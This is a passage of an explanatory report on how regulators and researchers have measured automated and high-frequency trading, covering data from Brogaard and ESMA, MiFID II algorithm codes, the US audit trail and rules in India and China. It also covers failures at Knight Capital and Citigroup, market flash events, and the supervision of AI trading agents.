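The shares of 41.1 and 42.8 percent add up to 83.9 percent, which counts trades between two high-frequency firms twice. Subtracting the 68.5 percent of dollar volume with such a firm on at least one side leaves 15.4 percent with one on both sides. High-frequency firms' share of all buying and selling is half of 83.9 percent, or about 42 percent, which is close to Hirschey's figure.

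The 77 percent estimate also falls when converted from participation to a share of buying and selling. High-frequency traders would have had about 47 percent if the two measures were related in the wider market as they were in the sample, and 52 percent if buyers and sellers met at random. Any error in the 77 percent estimate carries over to both figures, and that estimate extends results for 120 stocks on one exchange to the whole market. The sample included some small companies, but its average company was worth $17.6 billion, compared with $3.4 billion in a broader database, and the 26 firms were more active in larger stocks.

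High-frequency firms traded with each other slightly less than random pairing would predict (15.4 percent of dollar volume, against 17.6). Brogaard attributed this to the firms' similar strategies. Firms that want to buy the same stock at the same moment have to buy it from someone else.

The list leaves out the high-frequency desks of large banks such as Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, because those banks also trade for customers and NASDAQ could not separate the two kinds of trading. It also leaves out small firms and independent traders who sent their orders through another company's account. But it counts everything the 26 firms did, including any slower trading. The omissions are probably larger than this overcount, so 42 percent is more likely to be too low than too high as a measure of high-frequency trading in these stocks, and it is certainly too low as a measure of all automated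 trading.

A steady share of trades is also a poor measure of how much these firms would buy from a large seller, because a firm that will buy 100 shares at the best price can have the same share of trades as one that will buy 10,000. Their share hardly changed in September 2008, when Lehman Brothers failed, and they matched or set the best bid or offer about 65 percent of the time. But Brogaard found that they offered only about a quarter as many shares in the order book as other traders did.

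Researchers depended on exchanges and regulators for this kind of data. NASDAQ required them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Brogaard and colleagues noted that the CFTC had suspended outside researchers' access to its account-level futures data over confidentiality concerns.

### Two definitions in one market

ESMA's study of 100 European stocks found the wide gap described earlier between shares of value and shares of orders. It also compared a definition based on a list of firms with a second definition. The list covered 20 of the 394 trading groups in the data. ESMA compiled it from the firms' websites, newspaper articles and industry events, and discussed some of its choices with supervisors.

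The second definition used the lifetime of a firm's orders, meaning the time before the firm changed or canceled them, rather than the firm's business. Bouveret and colleagues ranked all of a group's changes and cancellations in a stock by speed. If the fastest 10 percent came within 100 milliseconds, they counted everything the group did in that stock as high-frequency trading, so the same group could qualify in one stock but not in another.

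The table shows both results for May 2013, as percentages of the total. Small discrepancies are due to rounding.

| | Firm list | Order lifetimes | Of which listed firms | Of which investment banks | Of which others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value traded | 24 | 43 | 19 | 22 | 2 |
| Trades | 30 | 49 | 25 | 23 | 2 |
| Orders | 58 | 76 | 55 | 19 | 1 |

Investment banks account for most of the gap. No bank was on the list, but the fastest quarter of banks changed or canceled orders faster than the median listed firm. The lifetime rule therefore added trading by banks equal to 22 percent of total value traded, and trading by other firms equal to 2 percent. It removed 5 percent that listed firms traded in stocks where they were too slow to qualify.

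A bank may have a fast market-making desk and a much slower desk that handles customers' orders. If the fast desk accounted for a tenth of the bank's cancellations in a stock, the rule could classify the customers' trades as high-frequency too. ESMA's data had a field for separating a bank's own trading from its customers', which would have helped, but the entries weren't reliable enough to use.

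ESMA treated the two results as bounds. Its announcement, reprinted in Mondo Visione's *ESMA Report Looks Into Extent Of HFT Activity In EU Equity Markets* (2014), gave a range of 24 to 43 percent of value traded. These estimates are useful but aren't strict limits. Counting every firm on the list and every group that passed the speed test would give 48 percent (the list's 24, plus 22 for banks and 2 for others).

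The bounds were sometimes unreliable for individual exchanges. At Borsa Italiana in Milan, the firm list gave 25 percent of value traded and the lifetime rule gave 20 percent, so the intended lower bound was above the upper bound. On Spain's exchange, the list gave zero because none of the listed firms was a direct member, while the lifetime rule gave 32 percent.

The choice of definition could also affect whether high-frequency trading appeared to rise or fall. Germany's law on high-frequency trading came into force on May 15, 2013, halfway through the sample. From the two weeks before that date to the two weeks after, high-frequency trading's share of value on Deutsche Börse's exchange fell from 23 to 19 percent by the firm list but rose from 34 to 36 percent by order lifetimes. Such short periods can't show much about the law's effects, and Bouveret and colleagues saw no clear pattern,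 but an official with only one of the two measures might well have seen one.

The choice of 100 milliseconds mattered as well:

| Cutoff for the fastest 10 percent | Value traded | Trades | Orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 milliseconds | 37% | 44% | 72% |
| 100 milliseconds | 43% | 49% | 76% |
| 500 milliseconds | 60% | 64% | 84% |

The data have no natural break that would make one of these cutoffs correct. A fixed cutoff also becomes easier to meet as computers improve, so measured high-frequency trading would grow even if every firm kept the same strategy. A cutoff based on the market's median avoids this problem, but the measure would not change if all firms became ten times faster, because the same ones would still be below the median.

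European officials considered both kinds of rule when they had to turn the law's phrase "high message intraday rates" into numbers. FIA (2015), the futures industry's trade association, described one option that would have covered firms that sent an average of two messages a second, or about 75,000 a day, and another that would have covered firms whose orders had a shorter median lifetime than the market's. The European Commission eventually chose fixed message rates of two a second in any one instrument or four a second across a trading venue, which let firms know in advance whether they qualified.

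ESMA's figures differ slightly between publications. Finextra's *HFT activity accounts for 22% of EU equity volume* reports on another ESMA publication, which used 100 stocks from nine countries and put high-frequency trading at about 22 percent of value and 60 percent of orders, compared with 24 and 58 percent in the first. A reader who took the two pairs as consecutive years would see a trend that might not exist.

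### European codes for decisions and execution

The EU's Markets in Financial Instruments Directive II (MiFID II) and its companion regulation, which took effect in January 2018, require much more direct evidence. An investment firm must report each trade to its national regulator. One field in the report gives a code for the person or algorithm within the firm that made the investment decision, and another gives a code for the person or algorithm responsible for carrying it out.

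Together, the fields separate cases that CME's single label combines:

| Investment decision | Execution | Example | CME's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | A trader chooses a stock and types in the whole order | Manual |
| Person | Algorithm | A trader chooses a stock, and an execution algorithm splits the order | Automated |
| Algorithm | Person | A model chooses a stock, and a trader types in the whole order | Manual |
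| Algorithm | Algorithm | A market-making program quotes prices all day | Automated |

A regulator could use these codes to calculate the share of trading in European stocks that followed an algorithm's investment decision. That share would be a much closer measure of delegated authority than any based on messages or speed, because it would exclude programs that only carry out a person's choice. Trading venues also keep both codes in their order records, including those for orders that are never executed.

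According to FIA's *Defining High Frequency Trading* (2019), high-frequency firms must also obtain authorization, even if they trade only their own money, and store accurate, time-ordered records of all their orders, cancellations, trades and quotes. Regulators can ask for those records, so a study like ESMA's would no longer have to infer everything from what reached the exchanges.

The codes have gaps. If a customer chooses the stock, the broker leaves the decision field empty because nobody at the broker made the decision. If that customer is a pension fund that uses its own trading model and has no reporting duty, the model will not appear in any report. When a person and an algorithm both help execute an order, the firm decides which was primarily responsible using criteria it set in advance, so two firms with identical arrangements could reach different answers.

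Firms also make up the codes themselves. A code has to refer consistently to one set of program instructions or one strategy, but it means nothing outside the firm. A regulator can see that algorithm 17 made a decision, but not what it is allowed to trade or how much it can lose. If two firms rent the same program from the same supplier, their reports will probably show two unrelated codes. The reports could therefore give a good estimate of the share of trading that algorithms decide, but a poor one of how many distinct programs make those decisions.

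### The American audit trail

By contrast, the SEC's new records mostly identify traders and track their orders, and contain little information about whether an algorithm made the decision. The SEC proposed a rule for identifying large traders in April 2010, three weeks before the Flash Crash, and adopted it in July 2011. Anyone who trades at least 2 million shares or $20 million of listed securities in a day, or 20 million shares or $200 million in a month, must register with the SEC, which assigns them an identifier. Brokers attach the identifier to the trader's records and give those records to the SEC on request.

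The identifier would have shortened part of the work after May 6, since investigators could have used it to combine one firm's trades from several brokers. But it covers large traders of every kind, and a mutual fund that sends each order by hand gets the same sort of number as a high-frequency firm.

In January 2013, the SEC began using the Market Information Data Analytics System (MIDAS), which it bought from a trading technology company. MIDAS collects the detailed data feeds that exchanges sell, which include orders, changes, cancellations and trades, timestamped to the microsecond. This let the SEC study the market's order flow without asking each exchange for records. The SEC publishes statistics from the system, such as the ratio of cancellations to trades.

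Those statistics have the same weakness as the message proxy of Hendershott and colleagues. The feeds are anonymous, so MIDAS can show that somebody canceled an order after two milliseconds but not who did it, or whether the same trader had orders on another exchange.

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) was supposed to connect orders to the people behind them. It follows each order from the broker that receives it, through any other brokers, to the venue where it trades or to its cancellation. The SEC proposed the CAT in the month of the Flash Crash, and brokers began reporting their stock orders ten years later.

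| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2010 | The SEC proposes the audit trail |
| July 2012 | The SEC adopts the rule and tells the exchanges and FINRA to design the system |
| November 2016 | The SEC approves their plan |
| 2019 | A FINRA subsidiary takes over after the first contractor misses its deadlines |
| June 2020 | Brokers begin reporting stock orders |
| 2024 | Brokers complete the phase-in of customer records |
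| February 2025 | The SEC lets brokers stop sending individual investors' names, addresses and birth years |
| July 2025 | A federal appeals court throws out the SEC's 2023 order on who pays |

Much of the delay came from disagreements about money and privacy. By 2024 the system cost roughly $250 million a year to run, several times what the SEC had expected when it approved the plan. The SEC's 2023 order allowed exchanges to pass their share of the cost on to brokers. The court's decision reopened the question of how to divide the cost but did not require the exchanges to shut the system down.

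The privacy objection was that a single database would hold personal information about everyone who bought a share. Removing names and addresses partly addressed this objection. Regulators can still link orders by the same investor because each customer has a coded identifier, and they can ask the broker for a name when they need one.

With this database, the staff who spent nearly five months on the 2010 report could have followed orders across stock venues much sooner. CAT is less suited to measuring automation because, unlike European reports, it does not require a broker to name the algorithm that made an investment decision. An analyst could still classify accounts by their behavior, as Kirilenko and colleagues did for the E-mini, and apply the same tests to the whole stock market. The result would depend on the tests, as ESMA's did.

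### Registration in India and China

Since 2012, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) has required brokers to attach an identifier supplied by the exchange to every algorithmic order. SEBI defines these orders broadly, as any generated by automated execution logic.

Such tags also let a regulator calculate profits. In a 2024 study of stock-index and single-stock futures and options, SEBI reported that algorithms produced 97 percent of foreign investors' trading profits and 96 percent of those of firms trading for their own account in the year to March 2024. Profit depends on prices, skill and luck as well as on how much a program trades, so these figures do not mean that algorithms did 97 percent of foreign investors' trading.

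In February 2025 SEBI extended the system to individual investors who connect their own programs to a broker, in phases that ran to April 2026. The rules distinguish programs whose logic a user can see and reproduce from those whose logic is hidden. A provider of hidden logic must register as a research analyst, keep a report explaining each program, and register a program again if its logic changes. Volume figures alone might not reveal such a change.

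China requires investors to report their trading programs before using them. Its stock exchanges introduced reporting for program trading in October 2023, and national rules followed a year later. In these rules, the term means trading by computer program, whereas the NYSE uses it for trading baskets of stocks. Investors must report the account, the amount and sources of its funds, the type of strategy, the software, and the highest number of orders they expect to send in a second and in a day. An account that sends at least 300 orders and cancellations in a second, or 20,000 in a day, counts as high-frequency and faces closer supervision.

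Several of these items describe what a program could do. The size of the account and its borrowing set a rough limit on the money at risk, and the maximum order rate limits how quickly the program can act. An investor that raised those limits would have to update its report even if it had not yet used the higher limits. Investors write the reports themselves, which makes some of the items hard to verify. Exchanges can check a declared order rate against the orders they receive, but a strategy described as "market making" could be anything from a fixed pricing rule to a program that rewrites its rules every night.

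### Published shares for US and European stocks

The public figures are still out of date despite these newer records. ESMA's figure of 24 to 43 percent covers high-frequency trading in 100 stocks in May 2013, more than four years before European firms began reporting algorithm codes. The SEC's 2010 statement that high-frequency trading was typically at least half of US stock volume relied on press reports, and the statistics the SEC regularly publishes from MIDAS do not include the share of trading that is automated.

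Private estimates are easier to find but harder to check. *Understanding High Frequency Trading* quotes estimates from the consultancy TABB Group that high-frequency trading made up 51 percent of stock trades in the United States in 2012 and 39 percent of the value traded in Europe. These figures are not directly comparable, because the American one is a share of trades and the European one is a share of value. In ESMA's data, both estimates were 6 percentage points higher when measured by trades instead of value. TABB used both public and proprietary information, so an outsider could not recalculate its figures in the same unit.

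## What later trading failures showed that volume figures had not, 2012 to 2022

In 2011 and 2012, the stockbroker Knight Capital handled about 10 percent of all trading in US-listed stocks, counting its customers' trades and its own. One of its programs, an order router called SMARS, handled about 1 percent or a little more. On August 1, 2012, SMARS made so many unintended trades in 45 minutes that Knight lost more than $460 million.

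Even a perfect count of automated trading in July 2012 would have given no warning, because the router normally handled a modest volume. These figures come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the SEC's case against Knight. The firm neither admitted nor denied the findings.

### The eighth server at Knight Capital

SMARS had little discretion. It received a customer's order, split it into smaller ones, and chose which exchanges or other venues to send them to. It did not decide what to buy or sell, and it was supposed to stop once the customer's order was complete.

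The router had once used a function called Power Peg, with a counter that added up the shares traded and stopped the function once the order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, it moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. After the move, Power Peg would keep sending orders indefinitely if anything switched it on.

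In July 2012, Knight wrote new code so that its customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange program for individual investors' orders. The code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a setting attached to an order) that had once activated that function. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

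When trading opened on August 1, seven servers worked correctly, but on the eighth the flag switched on Power Peg. For each customer order it received, that server kept sending orders even after another part of Knight's system had recorded the customer order as complete. SMARS made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for 397 million shares, while processing 212 small customer orders. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of stock it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion it didn't own.

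Knight's staff had a chance to prevent this. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled." Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened, the technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

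Knight's unwanted trades accumulated in an account with a $2 million position limit, but the limit was not connected to the router, and the positions grew to more than 3,000 times that amount. Knight's main monitoring screen showed positions only after the trades had happened, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. It didn't display the limits or raise an automatic alarm. A separate cap on prices did not apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the opening auction.

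That morning, Knight's share of trading in the affected stocks was far above its average. In 37 of them, its trades made up more than half of the volume during the 45 minutes, and prices moved by more than 10 percent.

### The Market Access Rule

Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent this kind of accident. The SEC adopted the Market Access Rule in November 2010, six months after the Flash Crash, and most of it applied from July 2011. It covers brokers with direct access to exchanges, whether they trade for customers, trade with their own money, or let customers send orders under the broker's name.

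These brokers must have two kinds of pre-trade risk limits. One blocks orders that would take a customer, or the broker as a whole, past a credit or capital threshold set in advance. The other blocks likely errors, such as duplicate orders or orders that fall outside set price and size limits, either individually or together over a short period.

If a broker sets its capital threshold at $100 million and its positions and outstanding orders already total $98 million, its system should reject a new $5 million order, even if the order looks ordinary. Knight had no automatic threshold for the whole firm, and the position limits for its trading groups did not count outstanding orders.

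A capital threshold would have been useful because it doesn't depend on anyone foreseeing the fault. A limit of, say, $50 million would have stopped the router even if Knight's engineers knew nothing about Power Peg. The SEC noted that a second check of the eight servers could have prevented the accident, but that check would have caught only this kind of mistake.

The rule also requires a written description of the controls, regular reviews, and an annual certification by the chief executive. In its first review, Knight listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The certification stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but not that it complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error but still treated it as a violation.

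In an earlier accident, in October 2011, a Knight trading desk mistakenly quoted prices based on test data left over from a weekend exercise, and the firm lost almost $7.5 million. Knight fixed the system involved but did not broadly review whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The trading loss was almost 40 times as large, so it had already given other brokers a much stronger reason to check their routers.

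### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Nearly ten years later, a trader in London sent a far larger order by mistake. On May 2, 2022, a public holiday in Britain, the trader wanted to sell $58 million of European stocks for Citigroup Global Markets, Citigroup's international broker-dealer. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describe what followed. The Prudential Regulation Authority is the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms.

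The trader meant to enter 58 million as the value of the basket but typed it into the field for the number of index units. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to about $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks in 13 countries. The trader checked one other field, which should have shown the value, but a price feed had failed and the system had used −1 as the price, so the field showed −58,000,000, which looked right. Other fields on the same screen showed the true total.

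At 8:56 a.m., the system displayed 711 warnings in a single window, with 18 visible at a time. Some were hard blocks, which canceled their orders and which a trader could not override. Most were soft blocks, which a trader could dismiss. The trader dismissed them all without reading to the end. One warning would have shown the basket's total value, but because of the failed feed it showed only a message that the total could not be found. A final window then showed the correct value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK."

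| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Canceled by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Accepted for execution | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended by later controls | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader canceled the basket | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

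The execution algorithm worked as designed. It was set to spread the sales over the rest of the day, following each stock's usual trading pattern. Unlike the algorithm in the 2010 crash, it did not sell faster as trading volume rose. It had sold less than 1 percent of the $189 billion when the trader canceled the basket at 9:10. Even so, an index of European stocks outside Britain fell just over 4 percent within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

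The team that monitored these orders was on leave and at 8:48 had handed the job to a desk that normally watched clients' orders. That desk received 284 alerts about very large orders but did not escalate them. Its staff called other trading desks and checked the news to find out why the market was falling. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had canceled the basket and followed up four hours later. The trader had found the mistake alone, after noticing a rapidly growing short position on a risk screen at 9:07.

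The main missing control was a hard limit on the value of a whole basket. Citigroup had introduced one on its New York desk in 2013 but never in London. London had a hard limit of $2 billion for each stock in a basket, which would have allowed a basket of 349 stocks worth up to $698 billion, provided no order exceeded a separate limit of 200 million shares.

Within two weeks, Citigroup cut the limit for each stock to $250 million and gave London a basket limit of $4 billion, the same as New York's. The new basket limit would have stopped the order of May 2. But $4 billion is almost 70 times the amount the trader meant to sell and nearly three times the amount actually sold, so a smaller mistake could still get through. Citigroup also added a limit based on each stock's average daily volume, which might catch some of these mistakes.

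The two regulators fined the firm a total of about £61.6 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority and the firm's own auditors had repeatedly criticized its trading controls since 2018. Another warning sign came in May 2018, when a London desk bought 2 million shares of one company without a price limit in a closing auction, which cost the firm $2.7 million.

### Reading authority from limits

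Knight and Citigroup both had low limits that could not stop an order. Knight had a $2 million limit on one account, and Citigroup's London desk had a $100 million soft block on baskets. Both firms would have looked cautious to someone collecting these numbers. But if we count only limits that act without a person's agreement, Knight's SMARS router had no limit on the firm's total exposure, and the London desk could send a basket worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

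Neither program had much discretion, since people had already chosen what to buy or sell. The dangerous part of each program's authority was the amount of money it could commit, which ordinary trading volume barely indicated.

In March 2020, when the pandemic was making prices unusually volatile, a Citigroup desk changed a control that suspended trading in a stock after a large price move, raising the threshold from 5 to 15 percent. Nobody reviewed the threshold for more than two years. The higher threshold let the bank's algorithms keep selling further into a falling market, but it did not affect their trading on calm days. On May 2, 2022, the control suspended only eight orders. The FCA concluded that it would have suspended more at 5 percent.

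A regulator could ask firms for a list of their limits, but the lists may be wrong. An outside review of Citigroup in 2022 found one threshold recorded incorrectly and some controls missing from the inventory. Knight's description of its controls at first left out one of its trading groups, and it did not cover a market-making desk until July 2012, almost a year after the rule took effect.

Testing a firm's controls is more reliable than listing them. The firm can send a deliberately oversized order through a test version of its systems and see where it stops. Citigroup tested its systems one at a time, and the Prudential Regulation Authority criticized it for not testing how an order would pass through all of them.

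These cases don't show how common such loose limits are, because regulators examined both firms after something had gone wrong. Finding out would require checking the limits at firms that have had no accident.

### When trading halts caused trouble

Circuit breakers back up the limits inside firms. In the United States, price bands prevent individual stocks and funds from trading too far from their recent average price. If a security's price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in that security pauses for five minutes. All stock trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent from its previous close. Larger falls can trigger another halt or close the market for the day.

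On Monday, August 24, 2015, both kinds of circuit breaker worked poorly. SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, opened 5.2 percent below Friday's close and was down 7.8 percent by 9:35 a.m., but by 9:40 it had risen above its opening price. SEC staff examined the episode in *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), whose main findings appear in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*.

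The New York Stock Exchange, which still involved people in its opening process on volatile days, had opened trading in only 38 percent of its S&P 500 companies by 9:35. The delay made exchange-traded funds hard to price, because market makers estimate a fund's value from the stocks it holds. In the opening minutes, the number of fund shares on offer near the best prices was more than 90 percent below normal. The prices of some funds fell far below the value of their holdings.

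Falling fund prices then hit the price bands, which paused trading. The pauses stopped other traders from buying the cheap funds, and some funds hit the upper band and paused again when prices rebounded, according to *ETFs* (2016) by the fund provider WisdomTree. There were 1,278 halts in total, 1,058 of them in 327 exchange-traded products, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. That is an average of more than three halts per affected product, or at least 16 minutes without trading.

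Late openings can't explain all of this. A large fund tracking NASDAQ stocks was extremely volatile even though those stocks opened on time. Also, 80 percent of exchange-traded products had no halt. The bands failed to stop trading during some of the largest falls. Shares in six very large companies fell more than 20 percent below their previous close soon after opening, but only one triggered a pause.

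The market-wide halt never triggered because the official S&P 500 index fell only 5.2 percent, short of the 7 percent threshold. The index used prices from each stock's main exchange, so it still used Friday's closing prices for New York stocks that had not opened. Based on current trades across all venues, the stocks held by SPY were down 8 percent. As with Citigroup's failed price feed, a safeguard relied on the wrong number. It is less clear whether a halt would have helped, since prices recovered within minutes without one.

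### Sterling's fall in October 2016

Currencies trade through many banks and platforms, so a halt on one exchange leaves the rest of the market open. Just after midnight in London on October 7, 2016, sterling fell about 9 percent against the dollar in less than a minute. The Bank for International Settlements, an organization of central banks, published the official account, *The sterling ‘flash event’ of 7 October 2016*, in 2017.

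| London time | Event |
|---|---|
| 00:07:03 | Sterling begins falling from $1.2600 |
| 00:07:11 | The price reaches $1.2494, with heavy but orderly selling |
| 00:07:15 | CME pauses sterling futures for 10 seconds; sterling reaches $1.24 in the main currency market |
| 00:07:29 | Sterling futures reach CME's lower price limit |
| 00:07:41 | Sterling trades at $1.1491 on a major platform |
| 00:09:29 | CME halts futures trading for two minutes |
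| About 00:20 | Prices settle about 2.2 percent below their starting level |

The gap between buying and selling prices widened sharply when CME paused its futures. Some automated market makers relied on those futures for prices and hedging, so the pause probably made it harder for them to keep quoting. The BIS could not separate the effect of the pause from that of the large price fall just before it. The pause may well have made the fall worse, but it cannot have started it, because the fall began 12 seconds earlier.

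In the 2010 crash, CME's five-second pause stopped nearly all E-mini trading and gave buyers time to return. CME normally handled only about 5 to 10 percent of sterling trading, so when it paused sterling futures during the 2016 crash, trading continued elsewhere without a useful price from CME.

Banks that had sold currency options also had to sell sterling as it fell, to limit their own risk. The Bank of England used data from 12 large dealers to calculate how much sterling they could have to sell at each price because of these hedges and customers' standing orders. The total was up to £3.5 billion, compared with just over £2 billion traded on the two main platforms studied during the ten minutes around the fall. Some banks could delay their hedges, so the actual selling was probably smaller. The £3.5 billion figure came from positions and rules, like the Brady task force's estimate of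 the sales required by portfolio insurance, so the Bank of England could in principle have calculated it the evening before.

Shares of trading would have been misleading in the sterling flash crash. The FCA's *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash* (2018) examined about 30,000 trades in sterling derivatives. Firms that were not dealers, including hedge funds, asset managers and high-frequency traders, increased their share of trading from 35 to 98 percent. But dealers had cut their own trading from about £32 million a second to £0.2 million. If all these figures cover the same trades, the other firms' trading also fell, from about £17 million a second to £10 million. The £32 million and £17 million figures are averages for a whole day, so some of the drop reflects the quiet hour in which the crash happened.

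### Five official accounts

The fifth case is the market for US government debt, where no investigator found a firm or program to blame. *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15*, a presentation by Carpenter, Chaboud and colleagues, reports that yields on 10-year Treasury notes fell abruptly and rebounded between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m. on October 15, 2014, without any apparent news. Five agencies investigated and published their findings in *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (U.S. Department of the Treasury, 2015). The law firm Proskauer quotes the report's finding that there was no "clear, single cause." Likely contributors included a drop in the number of orders waiting in the book.

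| Event | What the system could do | Limit that failed or was missing | Size and length | Loss | Investigators' data | Time to official account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight, 2012 | Split customers' orders and choose where to send them | No automatic capital limit for the firm | $6.65 billion of unwanted positions in 45 minutes | Over $460 million | Trades, code history and internal messages | 14 months |
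| Treasuries, 2014 | No single system identified | None identified | Yield moved 37 basis points that day; sharpest swing took 12 minutes | No known total | Nonpublic records from cash and futures markets | 9 months |
| US stocks and funds, 2015 | No single system identified | Market-wide halt used old prices; price bands repeatedly paused funds | SPY down 7.8%; back above its opening price within 10 minutes | No known total | Trades, quotes, halts and opening times | 4 months |
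| Sterling, 2016 | Many firms' programs could quote, hedge or withdraw | Halts covered futures only | Down about 9% in under a minute; settled after about 13 minutes | Nothing material at systemically important firms | Anonymous records from two platforms; data from 12 banks | 3 months |
| Citigroup, 2022 | Sell a basket gradually over the day | No hard limit on the basket's total value | $1.4 billion sold in 14 minutes | $48 million | Orders, alerts and control settings | 24 months |

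The accounts of single firms took longest, partly because regulators were also building legal cases and negotiating settlements. They explained the most, because investigators could follow an order through the firm's own systems. The other three accounts took less time but left the trigger uncertain. In the sterling case, the BIS could not rule out a typing error or deliberate manipulation, because the trading records it had were anonymous.

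Supervision of Treasury trading was also divided. Barnes pointed out in *SEC report on algo trading highlights lack of joint oversight* that, after a 2018 acquisition, CME could see most electronic trading in both Treasury securities and their futures, but no regulator could.

### How much harm these failures did

The lasting damage was smaller than one might expect from the price moves. On the day of the Treasury episode, the 10-year yield closed only 6 basis points below its opening level. SPY recovered about half of its loss by the close on August 24. Knight and Citigroup bore most of the measurable losses from their own mistakes, although people who traded at distorted prices could also lose money. But Knight's capital fell to a troubling level, and within a year its parent had merged with another trading company.

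The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) found that automated trading had improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, especially in stocks. It also cited studies showing that some kinds of algorithmic trading could make periods of stress worse. Both findings can be true because a program can offer slightly better prices on millions of ordinary trades and still stop quoting when prices fall sharply. An average over the whole year would mostly reflect the benefit, since ordinary trades make up most of it.

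People also contributed to several of the failures. A person typed Citigroup's order and dismissed the warnings, while automatic controls canceled or suspended most of it. In the sterling episode, some dealers stopped quoting prices by telephone before they stopped their programs. The BIS also noted that prices had sometimes jumped sharply in markets where people did all the trading. This makes it difficult to blame automation itself, but does not weaken the case for hard limits, which also protect against human mistakes.

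Quick recoveries are only partly reassuring. Anyone whose standing order sold sterling near $1.15 still lost money unless the other side agreed to cancel or reprice the trade. The BIS found no immediate threat to financial stability in the flash events up to 2016, but warned that a future one might last longer or fail to reverse.

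## AI agents in financial markets and what supervisors can see, 2024 to 2026

Knight's router and Citigroup's execution algorithm followed instructions people had written, so investigators could read the code or the settings afterward and learn why the orders went out. A firm that uses an AI agent gives it a goal and some tools, and the agent works out the steps. It might read company news, decide that an airline's shares look cheap, check the price of oil futures, and buy the shares while hedging against a rise in fuel costs. Given the same goal the next day, it might take steps that nobody at the firm has considered.

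### From rules to goals

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) describes three generations of financial automation. Programs first followed narrow rules, then machine-learning models made predictions, and now agents can carry out a series of tasks, from gathering data to placing the order. On this account, the generations differ mainly in how much of the work people hand over, and less in how sophisticated the model is.

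That large increase in discretion is hardly visible in the order itself. The table applies CME's definitions of manual and automated orders and ESMA's (2026) reading of European law, from its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*.

| Arrangement | CME's label | Algorithmic trading, on ESMA's reading | Decisions made without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent recommends a stock, and a trader types in the whole order | Manual | No | None |
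| An agent sets the price and quantity, and a trader approves each order | Automated | Yes | None |
| A market-making program quotes prices under a fixed formula | Automated | Yes | Price and timing |
| An agent pursues a profit target and chooses its own products and methods | Automated | Yes | Almost all, within its limits |

In the second case, ESMA reasons that a trader's approval doesn't change the fact that a computer chose the price or quantity. This seems sensible, given how little a person may check before clicking (the Citigroup trader dismissed 711 warnings without reading to the end). But it means the same category covers an agent with no delegated authority and one with a great deal. The algorithm codes in European trade reports don't distinguish the last two rows either, because for both they would show an algorithm making the decision and an algorithm carrying it out.

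An agent's behavior can also change after its owner has tested it. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, imagine a hedge fund whose trading model retrains every month and relies on a language model rented from another company. If the supplier upgrades its model, the fund's trades may change even though nothing in the system is broken. Aldridge and Krawciw argue that ordinary trading controls check whether an order is permitted but not whether the strategy behind it is still the one the firm approved.

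This is a good argument against relying on a single test before launch, but a weak one against hard limits. A cap on the firm's total exposure would stop a runaway agent just as it would have stopped Knight's router. Limits do much less against an agent that manipulates prices with small, permitted orders.

### Products on offer and measured use

Gong's survey of trading agents includes TradingAgents, a system in which separate agents act as analyst, trader and risk manager, and a benchmark that compares agents in live stock and cryptocurrency markets. Individual investors can also build their own agents, and an opinion article in Advisor Perspectives suggested that these investors might be more adventurous than large firms. These sources do not show how much trading is done by agents.

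The best figures on use come from the fourth survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (October 2026). According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), 80 percent of respondents had deployed AI agents, but most of those agents only recommended actions to people, and 2 percent of respondents had given agents broad autonomy. Fewer than 10 percent were using or planning to use agents for tasks such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers.

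These percentages come from a small group of firms. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded but that most of its detailed findings are based on 105 full responses. If the 2 percent figure is also based on those 105, it represents about two firms.

Those two firms could be very small or very large, and the survey counts every firm equally, so the 2 percent can't be converted into a share of trading. The ten largest users of AI accounted for 62 percent of the systems that respondents considered highly important. But the Bank and the FCA asked firms what their agents were allowed to do, which is closer to a measure of delegated authority than anything in an exchange's order records.

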